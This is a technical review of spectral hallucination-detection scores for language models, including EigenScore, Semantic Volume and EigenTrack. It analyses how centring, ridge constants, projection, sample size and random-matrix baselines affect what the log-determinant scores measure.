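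Mixtures cause problems even when no answers repeat. Jung and Marron describe an example, due to John Kent, in which each vector is drawn with equal probability from a narrow or a wide Gaussian cloud. The population eigenvalues are all equal, but the vectors have two different lengths, so the Gram matrix never approaches a multiple of the identity. A model that sometimes refuses briefly and sometimes explains at length could produce a similar mixture. Scaling every embedding to length one removes the difference in lengths, but it doesn't solve the general problem that answers fall into distinct types.

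The number of zero eigenvalues still follows from algebra for any embedding. Unequal sample eigenvalues alone still do not show that the population eigenvalues are unequal, and the effective dimension, rather than d, indicates how unequal to expect the sample eigenvalues to be. The general law for unequal population eigenvalues should replace the Marchenko–Pastur formula for predicting the whole spectrum. This law requires the population eigenvalues as input. Ten answers are too few to estimate them, but several hundred answers to a few representative prompts can give a usable approximation.

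Other questions need simulation with vectors that imitate the real ones, such as how a single eigenvalue varies at K = 10 when the effective dimension is also near 10, what effect repeats and mixtures have, and whether a strong direction near the threshold would be visible. Bandeira and colleagues similarly caution that counting the eigenvalues above the noise edge is often too simplistic a way to find the number of real components, because real datasets are finite and their noise may be non-Gaussian or differ between directions. One alternative they describe is to shuffle the data. Here, that would mean shuffling each coordinate's values among the ten answers and recomputing the spectrum. Shuffling destroys the correlations between coordinates but preserves each coordinate's variance, so it gives a noise baseline that doesn't assume equal variances.

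### EigenTrack's use of the law

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Marchenko–Pastur law directly to detect hallucinations. It analyses a single answer while the model is still writing it, so its samples are tokens rather than repeated answers. At each step, it takes the hidden states of the most recent tokens, joins the vectors from several layers end to end, and computes the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. It summarises these in 22 features, including the leading eigenvalues, the gaps between them, the entropy, and two measures of distance from the Marchenko–Pastur curve. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled examples, classifies the answer from the sequence of these features. The hypothesis is that factual text produces strong directions that stand out from the noise, while the spectrum of a hallucination moves closer to the Marchenko–Pastur curve.

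EigenTrack performs well on its benchmark, reaching an AUROC of 0.894 for LLaMa-7B, against 0.810 for EigenScore. The comparison is uneven because EigenTrack is trained on labelled examples and EigenScore is not. Good detection also would not show that the law is a suitable baseline, and the argument that it is suitable is weak.

Ettori and colleagues justify using the law by noting that models normalise their activations at each layer, which they say leaves token vectors with a mean near zero and weakly correlated coordinates. But this normalisation subtracts the average of each vector's own coordinates, as EigenScore does, so a coordinate can still have a large average across tokens. Neighbouring tokens also aren't independent samples, because the model computes each hidden state from the tokens before it. The paper also misstates the threshold of the spiked model. It requires a population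 eigenvalue above the upper edge, (1 + √γ)² in units of the noise variance, but the correct threshold is 1 + √γ. For ten samples in 4,096 dimensions, the paper's threshold is 451 instead of 21.

The baseline is also nearly flat for the windows of 25 to 50 tokens that Ettori and colleagues recommend. For 50 tokens and a single layer with 4,096 coordinates, the law puts all the nonzero eigenvalues between 65 and 101, and joining several layers narrows the relative range further. Distance from such a flat curve roughly measures how uneven the eigenvalues are, which the entropy and the leading eigenvalues already capture. To show that the law itself contributes something, Ettori and colleagues would have to remove only the two distance features or replace the curve with another flat reference. They do neither. They compare sets of three features, which give AUROCs from about 0.70 to 0.79 for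 LLaMa-7B, and report that the best sets include the distance from the law alongside leading eigenvalues and gaps.

The labels are also open to doubt. For each passage, the researchers asked the model either the question that belonged to it or an unrelated question written by another model. They treated responses to the matching questions as factual and responses to the unrelated ones as hallucinated, and used a larger model to check the answers' consistency. A detector could score well by recognising that the question doesn't match the passage. The reported spectra are hard to interpret too, because hallucinated sequences have larger leading eigenvalues but also flatter spectra with higher entropy. Both can be true if hallucinated sequences have larger total variance, but then the classifier may be responding to the scale of the activations rather than their resemblance to noise.

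*Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) links random-matrix behaviour to correct answers. It measured the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues of attention matrices, which record how much each token draws on the others, in Llama-3-8B on the same benchmark family, HaluEval. Neighbouring eigenvalues of typical random matrices are rarely very close together, while independently placed eigenvalues often are. The spacing resembled that of random matrices for correct answers and that of independently placed eigenvalues for hallucinations. Resemblance to a random matrix is therefore not a general sign of error, though this doesn't refute Ettori and colleagues, who used different matrices and a different statistic. EigenTrack's results support using spectral features in a trained detector, but don't establish whether the activations behind a hallucination are closer to Marchenko–Pastur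 noise than those behind a correct answer.

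## Centring, projection and the constant added to the matrix

Before finding the eigenvalues for a spectral score, researchers must choose which mean to subtract, whether to divide the matrix by the number of coordinates, what constant to add, and whether to project the vectors onto fewer dimensions. Papers tend to give these choices a line or two, but some of the choices can change a log-determinant more than real disagreement among the answers does. The calculations below use natural logarithms unless stated otherwise.

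### Subtracting the coordinate mean or the average answer

EigenScore centres each answer's embedding by subtracting the mean of that embedding's own coordinates, which can give different eigenvalues from subtracting the mean embedding across answers. Suppose two identical answers both have the embedding (1, 2, 6). The coordinates average 3, so EigenScore's centring turns both vectors into (−2, −1, 3), with squared length 14, and the Gram matrix has eigenvalues 28 and 0. Subtracting the mean embedding turns both vectors into zero, so both eigenvalues are 0.

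In 4,096 dimensions, EigenScore's centring removes only the direction in which all coordinates are equal. It removes the answers' shared mean only if that mean lies along this direction. Otherwise most of the mean remains and produces one large eigenvalue. Chen and colleagues report the eigenvalues for a question about ice hockey to which LLaMA-7B always answered "the detroit red wings". The largest is 5.235 and the other nine are 0.001, which is the ridge term. If they had subtracted the average answer, all ten would be 0.001.

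Suppose each of ten embeddings is the sum of a common vector with squared length 100 and an individual deviation with squared length 1. The deviations are perpendicular to one another and to the common vector, and every vector's coordinates average zero. The Gram matrix then has 101 on the diagonal and 100 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1,001 once and 1 nine times. Subtracting the average embedding from each embedding replaces the 1,001 with zero. This kind of centring always produces at least one zero eigenvalue, because the centred vectors add up to zero and any nine of them determine the tenth.

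The table gives EigenScore, computed with its ridge of 0.001, and the von Neumann entropy, computed without a ridge, for both matrices. It also gives the values after doubling each of the two squared lengths in turn.

| | EigenScore, coordinate mean subtracted | EigenScore, average answer subtracted | Entropy, coordinate mean subtracted | Entropy, average answer subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
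| Common vector 100, deviations 1 | 0.692 | −0.690 | 0.071 | 2.197 |
| Common vector 200, deviations 1 | 0.761 | −0.690 | 0.039 | 2.197 |
| Common vector 100, deviations 2 | 1.315 | −0.066 | 0.128 | 2.197 |

The shared mean has little effect on the log-determinant. Doubling its squared length adds 0.07 to EigenScore, while doubling the scatter adds 0.62, because the mean affects only one of the ten logarithms. The effect can still matter when the mean differs a lot between prompts. If one prompt's mean has ten times the squared length of another's, its score is 0.23 higher, the same increase as from 29 per cent more scatter.

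The entropy depends far more on the centring. If the mean answer is left in, doubling it cuts the entropy by almost half, although the answers disagree as much as before. If the mean answer is subtracted, the entropy stays at log 9 even when the scatter doubles. An uncentred entropy therefore changes when the answers move apart only because it includes the mean. Subtracting the mean is appropriate for studying the shape of a spectrum, and reptrix, a software library for measuring the quality of representations, does so before its principal component analysis. Anyone who subtracts it for an uncertainty score should also report the total scatter. They also need a rule for identical answers, because the centred matrix is then all zeros and the entropy is 0/0.

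### Differences between versions of EigenScore

The published formula doesn't divide the matrix by d, but it is easy to do so by accident. The standard covariance functions in NumPy and PyTorch treat each row of an array as a variable. Given ten answers as rows, they subtract each answer's coordinate mean and divide by d − 1, which is 4,095 here, so every entry is 4,095 times smaller than in EigenScore's matrix. Chen and colleagues' printed eigenvalues are compatible with either version. The eigenvalue of 5.235 for ten identical answers implies a squared embedding length of 0.52 without the division and about 2,140 with it.

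The same eigenvalues do show that Chen and colleagues used base-10 logarithms. For the ice-hockey question, the average natural logarithm is −6.05 and the average base-10 logarithm is −2.63, which is the score they print. Switching to natural logarithms multiplies every score by 2.30, which can't affect AUROC but does affect thresholds. In their worked cases, Chen and colleagues treat scores above −1.74 as hallucinations. The highest score among those eleven cases is −2.42 in natural logarithms, so a user who switched to them but kept the threshold would flag none of the cases.

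The open-source library LM-Polygraph implements uncertainty methods for language models. Its *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore* follows the published formula, without dividing by d, and takes natural logarithms. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) uses EigenScore as a baseline for its detector and also states it with the coordinate mean subtracted and no division by d. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 hallucination detectors on shared sets of answers, departs further from the original. Its EigenScore uses a different layer, a different way of combining tokens and half as many answers.

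| Version | Mean subtracted | Divisor | Logarithm | Embedding | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Coordinate mean | None in the formula | Base 10 in the printed scores | Last token, middle layer | 10 |
| LM-Polygraph | Coordinate mean | None | Natural | Last generated token, middle layer | Set by the user |
| OpenHalDet | Not specified | Not specified | Base 10 | Average over answer tokens, last layer by default | 5 |

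All three add 0.001 to the eigenvalues. Of their differences, the choice of embedding is the most likely to change which prompts score highest. When Chen and colleagues compared embeddings on conversational questions, layers near the middle worked much better for detecting errors than the first or last layers, and the last token worked better than an average over tokens. By default, *OpenHalDet* averages the last layer's embeddings over tokens, so its EigenScore results are for a variant that was weaker in the original experiments.

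Chen and colleagues truncate extreme activations at cut-offs taken from a running store of 3,000 recent token embeddings, so the same question can get a slightly different score depending on which questions came before it. In their tests, truncation raised AUROC by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. Computing the cut-offs once in advance would remove the dependence on order, but it lowered AUROC from 80.4 to 79.9 per cent on the conversational questions and from 76.5 to 75.3 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Anyone who needs reproducible scores may find that loss acceptable.

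### How dividing by d strengthens the ridge

Without a ridge, dividing the matrix by d would subtract the same number from every log-determinant and leave the ranking alone. With a fixed ridge α, each eigenvalue λ contributes

ln(λ/d + α) = ln(λ + αd) − ln d.

The last term is the same for all prompts, so it does not affect their ranking. Dividing the eigenvalues by 4,096 and then adding a ridge of 0.001 therefore gives the same ranking as adding a ridge 4,096 times larger, about 4.1, to the undivided eigenvalues.

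A large ridge makes the score less sensitive to small eigenvalues. If λ grows by 1 per cent, ln(λ + α) grows by about 0.01 × λ/(λ + α), so λ/(λ + α) is the weight that the eigenvalue retains. This weight is close to 1 when λ is far above the ridge, exactly one half when they are equal, and close to 0 when λ is far below. In the example above, the nine eigenvalues of 1 have a weight of 0.999 without the division and 0.196 with it. Doubling the scatter therefore raises EigenScore by only 0.16 with the division, compared with 0.62 without it. Doubling the shared mean raises it by 0.07 in both versions, because the large eigenvalue is well above the ridge in both. The nuisance effect of the shared mean therefore grows from about a ninth of the effect of the scatter to more than two fifths.

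The division can also reverse a ranking. Suppose prompts A and B have the same largest eigenvalue. A's other nine eigenvalues are all 1, while B's are four of 20 and five of 0.05. Without the division, A's EigenScore is higher by 0.29, because B's five small eigenvalues lower its score. With the division, B's is higher by 0.52, because the ridge masks the small eigenvalues and the four large ones determine the ranking. Both rankings are arithmetically correct. The score favours answers that spread a little in every direction when the ridge is small, and answers that spread a lot in a few directions when it is large. A user who hasn't checked the divisor doesn't know which kind of spread the score is measuring.

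The effective ridge αd also changes with the model. For a model with 5,120 coordinates, the same code gives an effective ridge of 5.1 instead of 4.1. Models also differ in the typical size of their hidden states. Scaling embeddings to length one removes this difference in size but not the difference in αd.

### Repeated answers

Each repeat of an earlier answer adds an eigenvalue of zero, so its contribution comes from the ridge alone. With a ridge of 0.001, a repeat contributes −6.9 to the natural log-determinant, or −0.69 to EigenScore after dividing by ten. In base 10 these figures are −3 and −0.3. With Semantic Volume's constant of 10⁻¹⁰, each repeat contributes −23 in natural log.

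Chen and colleagues' eleven worked cases, all from Natural Questions, show how strongly this can affect the score. In each case, the number of eigenvalues above 0.001 equals the number of distinct answer strings, treating answers that differ only in capitalization as distinct.

| Distinct strings | Published EigenScore (base 10) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2.63 and −2.63 |
| 2 | −2.40 |
| 3 | −2.23 |
| 5 | −1.85 and −1.69 |
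| 6 | −1.61, −1.59 and −1.41 |
| 7 | −1.40 |
| 9 | −1.05 |

The score never falls as the number of distinct strings rises, and their correlation is 0.99. These are a few selected examples with mostly short answers, so the correlation will be weaker over a whole dataset. For long answers that never repeat word for word, the number of distinct strings would be the same for every prompt and couldn't explain differences between scores.

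Two of the cases with six strings show the problem. Asked when the Catholic Church stopped saying Mass in Latin, the model answered 1969 nine times out of ten and 1965 once, but it worded 1969 in several ways, such as "1969", "in 1969" and "around 1969". Asked who said a line about not going quietly into the night, it named Douglas MacArthur, Elvis Presley, Robin Williams, Robert Kennedy and Dwight Eisenhower. The first question scores −1.59 and the second −1.61, so by this measure the model was slightly more uncertain about the date, even though its answers to that question almost all agreed. In the second case, Kennedy's name counts as two strings because it appears both with and without a full stop after the middle initial. One of the six eigenvalues is only 0.005, about what one would expect from such a trivial difference, but it is still above the ridge and so raises the score.

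Differences in wording can change the log-determinant considerably, even though embeddings are meant to make them unimportant. Embeddings make the eigenvalues for these differences small, but the logarithm magnifies the gap between a small eigenvalue and zero. Rewording a repeated answer so that it produces an eigenvalue of 0.1 adds 4.6 to the log-determinant, whereas doubling the distances along a direction in which the answers already differ multiplies its eigenvalue by four and adds only 1.4.

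Dividing by d also helps by keeping the score from coming even closer to a count of strings. If Chen and colleagues' printed eigenvalues include this division, an undivided version, such as LM-Polygraph's, would make every nonzero eigenvalue 4,095 times larger but leave the repeats at 0.001. The gap between the new wording and the repeat would then grow from 4.6 to 12.9.

Sampling settings also affect the count. Chen and colleagues use a low temperature and sample only from the five most likely tokens at each step, and both settings make repeats more common. Raising the temperature can therefore raise the score by changing the wording, even if the model's uncertainty about the answer stays the same.

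### Is Semantic Volume's constant negligible?

Li and colleagues, who introduced Semantic Volume, argue that their constant of 10⁻¹⁰ only keeps the computation stable. They plot the spectral norm of the Gram matrix, which is its largest eigenvalue, for each question in their datasets and point out that the constant is tiny by comparison. For unit vectors the eigenvalues average 1 before any projection, so the largest is always at least 1 and the constant would be tiny by comparison for any data. A log-determinant is most sensitive to the smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 0.001, adding 10⁻¹⁰ changes its logarithm by only about 10⁻⁷, and the argument holds. If it is zero, the constant alone determines its contribution to the log-determinant, which is about −23.

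They also argue that exact repeats are rare in practice. This is plausible for their rewordings of questions, which another model writes as long, detailed sentences, but less so for short answers. Among the correct answers with the lowest Semantic Volumes, they show five samples for each of three questions: "Spain" five times, "Italy" five times, and "Ireland" four times with "Republic of Ireland" once. These are extreme cases, but the constant has the most influence at the extremes of the scale.

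A calculation with 20 answers per prompt, leaving out the projection step, shows the size of the problem. Prompt A gets 20 different wordings of one claim, with a cosine of 0.95 between any two. Its eigenvalues are 19.05 once and 0.05 nineteen times, and its Semantic Volume is −54. Prompt B gets two contradictory answers with orthogonal embeddings, each repeated word for word ten times. Its eigenvalues are 10, 10 and eighteen zeros, and its Semantic Volume is −410. By this score, the model appears far more certain on prompt B, where it contradicts itself. A ridge of 0.001 shrinks the gap but keeps the order. The von Neumann entropy reverses the order, with 0.33 for A and 0.69 for B.

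In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 10⁻¹⁰ rounds to exactly 1, so adding such a small constant to the diagonal does nothing. The eigenvalues that should be zero then come out as rounding errors, which may be around 10⁻⁶ and may be negative. Code for such a score should convert the embeddings to 64-bit numbers before forming the matrix, as *OpenHalDet* does for EigenScore.

### Projecting onto fewer dimensions

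When Semantic Volume reduces 20 rewordings to 10 principal components, the Gram matrix has rank at most 10, so at least ten of its eigenvalues are zero. With the constant of 10⁻¹⁰, these contribute about −230 to every score.

Li and colleagues prove that adding the same number to all scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change their method's decisions. The method picks the threshold that works best on 100 labelled examples, so the threshold moves with the scores. AUROC is unaffected for the same reason, so an offset of −230 that applies to every prompt is harmless.

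The reply fails when the number of zeros differs between prompts, because the offset then differs too. Twenty rewordings with at least ten distinct strings will normally have exactly ten zeros after the projection, so moderate repetition does not change the offset. But a prompt with only four distinct strings has sixteen zeros, which contribute −368, and this is 138 lower than the contribution from ten zeros. For answers, Li and colleagues keep 20 components, so the projection need not create any zeros, and every repeated answer adds one. The offset also changes with the number of samples and components, so a threshold tuned for one combination cannot be reused for another.

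Li and colleagues compared different numbers of components and found that projected embeddings gave better F1 scores than the original 1,536 coordinates. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases that are flagged. The best number of components depended on the task, and the method still beat various baselines when no projection was used. Li and colleagues suggest that projection separates the vectors better. If they chose the numbers of components using the same F1 scores, part of the gain could come from that selection.

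The effect of the projection also depends on which data were used to find the principal components, and the paper doesn't specify this. The components may have been fitted separately for each question. In that case, keeping ten components would keep the ten largest eigenvalues of the centred matrix and discard the rest, which would help a log-determinant because small eigenvalues influence it too much. Keeping 20 components for 20 answers would discard nothing, although standard software would subtract the average answer, which makes one eigenvalue zero.

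The other possibility is a single projection fitted to the embeddings of many questions. Its leading components would mostly reflect differences in subject, such as films versus geography. Answers to one question could disagree in ways these components miss, such as which of two actors played a part, and the projection would then remove the disagreement the score is supposed to measure.

The paper gives conflicting evidence about whether the projection is fitted separately to each question. The pseudocode places the projection inside the loop over questions, which suggests separate fits. But Li and colleagues also test the method with only five rewordings per question, and five vectors can't yield ten principal components. Unless they used fewer components for that test, they must have fitted the projection to vectors from more than one question.

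### Choosing and reporting the settings

The following procedure avoids most of these problems. It needs a few dozen prompts that the final evaluation will not use.

1. **Test the code on identical answers.** Pass it ten copies of one known vector. If all ten eigenvalues equal the ridge, the code subtracts the average answer. If one is larger, subtract the ridge from it and compare the result with ten times the vector's squared length after coordinate centring. The ratio gives the divisor, and the final score then reveals the base of the logarithm.

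2. **Choose the centring to suit the score.** For a log-determinant, subtract the average answer and leave out the eigenvalue that this forces to zero, so that the sum runs over K − 1 terms. For an entropy, either keep the mean and check whether its length varies between prompts, or subtract it and report the total scatter alongside.

3. **Count the distinct strings for each prompt.** If the count alone ranks the prompts almost as the score does, the embeddings are adding little. Computing the score only from prompts with the same count shows whether anything remains.

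4. **Set the ridge from harmless differences in wording.** Collect pairs of answers that mean the same thing, and find the typical size of the eigenvalues that they produce. The ridge should be several times larger, so that a new wording counts for little more than a repeat. In the example of prompts A and B, rewording produces eigenvalues of 0.05. A ridge of 0.1 still ranks A higher, but a ridge of 0.5 ranks the contradictory prompt B higher, as it should. Use the same value for all prompts, and repeat the analysis with a ridge ten times larger and ten times smaller. Data-driven shrinkage is an alternative to choosing the value by hand.

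5. **Avoid projection unless it has a clear purpose.** If it does, fit it on the separate prompts, fix the number of components in advance, and check that it preserves the differences between contradictory answers. Any correction for small-sample bias has to use the number of dimensions that remain after the projection.

6. **Keep K and all other settings the same for every prompt, and publish them.** A sufficient description would be "ten answers at temperature 1; last token, layer 16; average answer subtracted; no division by d; no projection; ridge 0.5; mean natural logarithm of nine eigenvalues; 64-bit arithmetic". Publishing the eigenvalues themselves is better still, since readers can then recompute the score with a different ridge or logarithm.

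## What a log-determinant from few samples measures

The papers that introduced EigenScore and Semantic Volume both justify their scores by interpreting the log-determinant as the differential entropy of the answers in embedding space. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) repeats this interpretation for models that take images as well as text. The argument holds for a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is known exactly but fails for ten answers in 4,096 dimensions, although the score still measures a well-defined quantity.

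### The entropy argument

Differential entropy extends Shannon's entropy to continuous variables by replacing the sum over probabilities with an integral over a density f, −∫ f log f. For a Gaussian in d dimensions with population covariance Σ, it is

h = ½ log det Σ + (d/2)(1 + log 2π).

The last term is the same for every prompt, so ranking prompts by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by log det Σ, the sum of the logarithms of Σ's eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues cite *Understanding Neural Networks with Logarithm Determinant Entropy Estimator* (Zhouyin and Liu, 2021) for the entropy formula. EigenScore is an average of log eigenvalues, so they conclude that it represents the entropy.

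Σ stands for the population covariance, with 4,096 eigenvalues, in the entropy formula, but for a 10 × 10 matrix computed from the sampled answers in EigenScore. The 4,096 × 4,096 sample covariance of the same answers has at least 4,086 zero eigenvalues, so its log-determinant is minus infinity. Adding the ridge α = 0.001 to its diagonal makes the log-determinant finite and equal to EigenScore's own log-determinant plus an offset of 4,086 × log 0.001, or about −28,225. Because this offset is the same for every prompt, EigenScore ranks prompts by the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to ten answers, with the ridge supplying the variance in 4,086 of its directions.

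Even with unlimited answers, the formula would only give an upper bound on entropy. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a Gaussian has the largest entropy of all distributions with the same mean and covariance. The gap can be wide when answers fall into groups. Suppose half the answers lie near −1 along one coordinate and half near +1, with a standard deviation of 0.01 within each group. The Gaussian formula gives 1.42, but the actual entropy is −2.49. Moving the groups out to −2 and +2 raises the Gaussian figure by 0.69 and leaves the actual entropy unchanged. An uncertainty score arguably should rise when two rival answers become more different, but it is then measuring distance rather than entropy.

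The textbook also notes that differential entropy is minus infinity for any distribution confined to fewer dimensions than the space it lies in. Strictly speaking, this applies to every prompt. A model with a limit on answer length can produce only finitely many strings, so its embeddings take only finitely many values and their distribution has no density.

Measuring entropy only within the directions that vary keeps the value finite. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) defines such an entropy for a Gaussian whose covariance has rank r. The definition is sound, but it makes prompts with different ranks hard to compare. Multiplying every embedding by 10 adds r × log 10 to the entropy, which is 4.6 for a prompt with two varying directions and 11.5 for one with five. Changing the scale of the embeddings can therefore change which prompt has the higher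 entropy.

### When samples outnumber dimensions

Suppose the answers are Gaussian and vary in every dimension. Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix and Optimal Estimation*, almost completely determine how well one can then estimate log det Σ from a sample. Chen and colleagues cite this work only as an example of using determinants to measure divergence, and don't discuss its limits.

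Let n be the number of samples minus one, and let S be the sample covariance with the average subtracted and a divisor of n. If d ≤ n, then as n grows,

(log det S − log det Σ − τ) / σ

approaches a standard normal distribution, where

τ = Σₖ [ψ((n − k + 1)/2) − log(n/2)] and σ² = Σₖ 2/(n − k + 1).

Both sums run from k = 1 to d, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The bias τ is always negative because sampling spreads the eigenvalues out, and those that come out too small lower the log-determinant more than those that come out too large raise it.

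Neither τ nor σ depends on Σ. Rotating and rescaling the data so that the population covariance becomes the identity changes log det S and log det Σ by the same amount, so the error has the same distribution for every Σ. Subtracting τ therefore removes the bias without knowledge of the true covariance. The corrected estimator is log det S − τ. Adding the constant in the entropy formula to half of this value gives an estimate of the entropy.

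With 20 samples in 10 dimensions, n is 19 and τ is −3.64, so the determinant is typically about 38 times too small. The standard deviation of the log-determinant is about 1.2. The table repeats this calculation for other dimensions. It uses the exact variance for Gaussian data, which is slightly larger than σ² at d = 10 and considerably larger at d = 19.

| Dimensions (20 samples) | Bias of log det S | Standard deviation | Lower bound on typical error of any estimator |
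|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 10 | −3.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 15 | −9.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 19 | −20.6 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

The last column gives the square root of a lower bound from another of Cai and colleagues' theorems. For any estimator, there are covariance matrices for which the expected squared error is at least 2d/n, or arbitrarily close to it. Accurate estimation therefore requires n to be much larger than d. In 4,096 dimensions, guaranteeing a typical error of 1 would take more than 8,000 answers to each prompt.

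The correction has less practical value than its size suggests. If every prompt has the same number of samples and dimensions, τ is the same for all of them, and subtracting it leaves AUROC unchanged. The correction matters when reporting an entropy or comparing prompts with different numbers of samples, but it can't remove the random error.

For ambiguous questions, Semantic Volume projects 20 rewordings onto 10 components, which is close to the second row. This is the most favourable case for reading the log-determinant as an entropy, provided that the projection doesn't depend on the rewordings being scored. For answers, Semantic Volume keeps 20 components of 20 samples. For Gaussian vectors with mean zero and no further centring, the standard deviation of the log-determinant is 3.4 for the answers and 1.2 for the rewordings.

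### When dimensions outnumber samples

Once d exceeds n, log det S is minus infinity, so the correction can't be applied. Cai and colleagues show that assuming a simple covariance structure, a common way around such problems, doesn't help here. Even in the simplest case, where Σ = a × I and the unknown a lies within fixed limits, the worst-case squared error of any estimator is at least a constant times d/n.

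Their proof uses two covariances that are hard to distinguish from the data, I and (1 + 1/√(nd)) × I. For ten answers in 4,096 dimensions, n is 9 and the variances differ by about half a per cent. But that difference appears in all 4,096 eigenvalues, so the log-determinants differ by about 21.

This result concerns the total log-determinant; the error per dimension is small. To estimate a, one can pool all the squared deviations, which amount to 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 independent squares. The relative error of the estimate is √(2/36,864), or 0.7 per cent. This gives an error of 30 in log det Σ over 4,096 dimensions, but only 0.007 per dimension, and the error per dimension shrinks to zero as d grows. If all directions are alike, ten answers are enough to measure the overall scale of the variation very well.

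A log-determinant computed from ten answers can't reveal small eigenvalues of the population covariance. For example, consider a population in which half of the 4,096 directions have a variance of 1.99 and the other half 0.01, and a second in which the variances are 1.9999 and 0.0001. Both have the same total variance, but the log-determinant of the second population's covariance is lower by 9,421, or 2.3 per dimension. The expected log-determinant of the ten-answer Gram matrix differs between the two by less than 0.001, because each answer combines all the directions and the large variances contribute far more than the small ones. Dividing by d helps with the scale but doesn't reduce this problem. Real embeddings have a long tail of weak directions, so their covariance is more like these examples than like a multiple of the identity.

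### The volume that ten answers span

The Gram determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the ten vectors, and for Gaussian vectors one can work out its distribution exactly. Suppose the vectors are independent, with mean zero and a variance of 1 in each of D directions, where D is at least K. Build the box one edge at a time. The squared length of the first vector is a sum of D squared normal variables, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with D degrees of freedom. The second vector multiplies the area by its height above the first. Only the D − 1 directions at right angles to the first vector contribute to this height, so its square has D − 1 degrees of freedom. The third height has lost two directions, and so on. A Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle, which makes the heights independent of one another. Therefore

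log det G = log χ²(D) + log χ²(D − 1) + … + log χ²(D − K + 1),

where the terms are independent and the brackets give the degrees of freedom. Cai and colleagues use the same identity with samples and dimensions exchanged. If the variance in each direction is v instead of 1, the sum increases by K log v. Subtracting the average answer removes one vector's worth of information, so with ten answers nine terms remain.

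The variance of the logarithm of a chi-squared variable with m degrees of freedom is ψ′(m/2), where ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function. This is about 2/m when m is large. For a score that averages the log eigenvalues, as EigenScore does, the noise is the square root of the sum of the ten variances, divided by 10. In the next table, every population has a total variance of 1, so the populations differ only in how many directions the variance is spread across. The table includes the ridge only where eigenvalues are zero.

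| Equal directions | Expected score, K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | Standard deviation, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.003 | 0.007 |
| 300 | −0.010 | −0.019 | −0.036 | 0.026 |
| 30 | −0.107 | −0.209 | −0.478 | 0.091 |
| 12 | −0.298 | −0.726 | −2.713 | 0.198 |

The score precisely measures the spread within the span of the ten answers but gives almost no information about the rest of the space. Reducing the number of directions from 4,096 to 300 changes the expected score by only 0.017, less than its standard deviation at 300 directions, while the full differential entropy drops from a finite value to minus infinity. With 4,096 directions, the score barely changes from one set of ten answers to the next, so someone who sampled repeatedly could mistake it for an accurate estimate of entropy.

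When D is much larger than K, the vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the score is close to the logarithm of the total variance. The logarithm of the average squared length is much simpler to calculate and gives nearly the same number. The determinant adds information only when the effective dimension is low enough for the answers to overlap, but the score is also noisier then. When the variance differs between directions, the standard deviation of the score is roughly √(2/(KD)), where D is now the participation ratio of the population, as long as D is well above K.

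### Why the score changes with the number of answers

The expected score falls as K increases in every row of the table, although the population stays the same. Each new vector has fewer directions left in which to add height, so the average log height declines. With 12 directions, the score drops steeply between K = 10 and K = 20 because 20 vectors in 12 dimensions produce eight zero eigenvalues, each of which contributes log 0.001.

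Repeated answers make this happen sooner. Suppose a model returns each of three fixed strings with equal probability, and their embeddings are orthogonal unit vectors. If the draws divide as evenly as possible, the score falls from −4.5 with 10 answers to −5.6 with 20 and −6.2 with 40, even though the model's uncertainty stays the same.

As the number of samples K goes to infinity, EigenScore converges to log α for every prompt and every model, where α is the ridge. This limit is −6.9 in natural logarithms. Before the ridge is added, the matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and these grow in proportion to K, so their logarithms grow far more slowly than K does. All the other eigenvalues equal α once the ridge is added, so only their contribution remains after division by K. The population limit therefore contains no information about uncertainty, and EigenScore is useful as a score only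 because K is finite.

Semantic Volume is a total over the sampled answers, not an average. Each answer is represented by a vector of length one, and a new vector's height above the space spanned by the earlier ones can't exceed its length. Leaving aside the projection and the tiny ridge term, adding an answer can therefore only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Li and colleagues use 20 answers for one set of trivia questions and 15 for questions on Wikipedia passages, so a threshold from one experiment would not suit the other even if the models were equally uncertain.

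Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on Natural Questions with 5 to 40 answers per question (K). AUROC rose until K was about 15 and then levelled off, and they recommend K = 20 as a compromise between AUROC and computation. Each comparison used the same K for every prompt, so the downward drift did not affect the results. A user who chose a threshold at K = 10 needs a new one when switching to K = 20.

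It is possible to define a volume whose meaning doesn't change with K. Pronzato, Wynn and Zhigljavsky (2014), in *Extended generalised variances, with applications*, study the simplex formed by k + 1 independent draws: a line segment for two draws, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four. For any distribution with a finite covariance, Gaussian or not, the expected squared volume is

(k + 1)/k! × eₖ(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_d),

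where the ℓ's are the population eigenvalues and eₖ is the sum of all products of k different ones. When k = d there is only one such product, the determinant of the population covariance. For ten answers k is 9, and it follows that the product of the nine nonzero eigenvalues of the centred Gram matrix has an expected value of 9! × e₉. So the ten-answer determinant does have a population target, but the target is a sum of products of nine eigenvalues, and with twenty answers it would be a sum of products of nineteen. The logarithm of the determinant is still biased as an estimate of the logarithm of this target.

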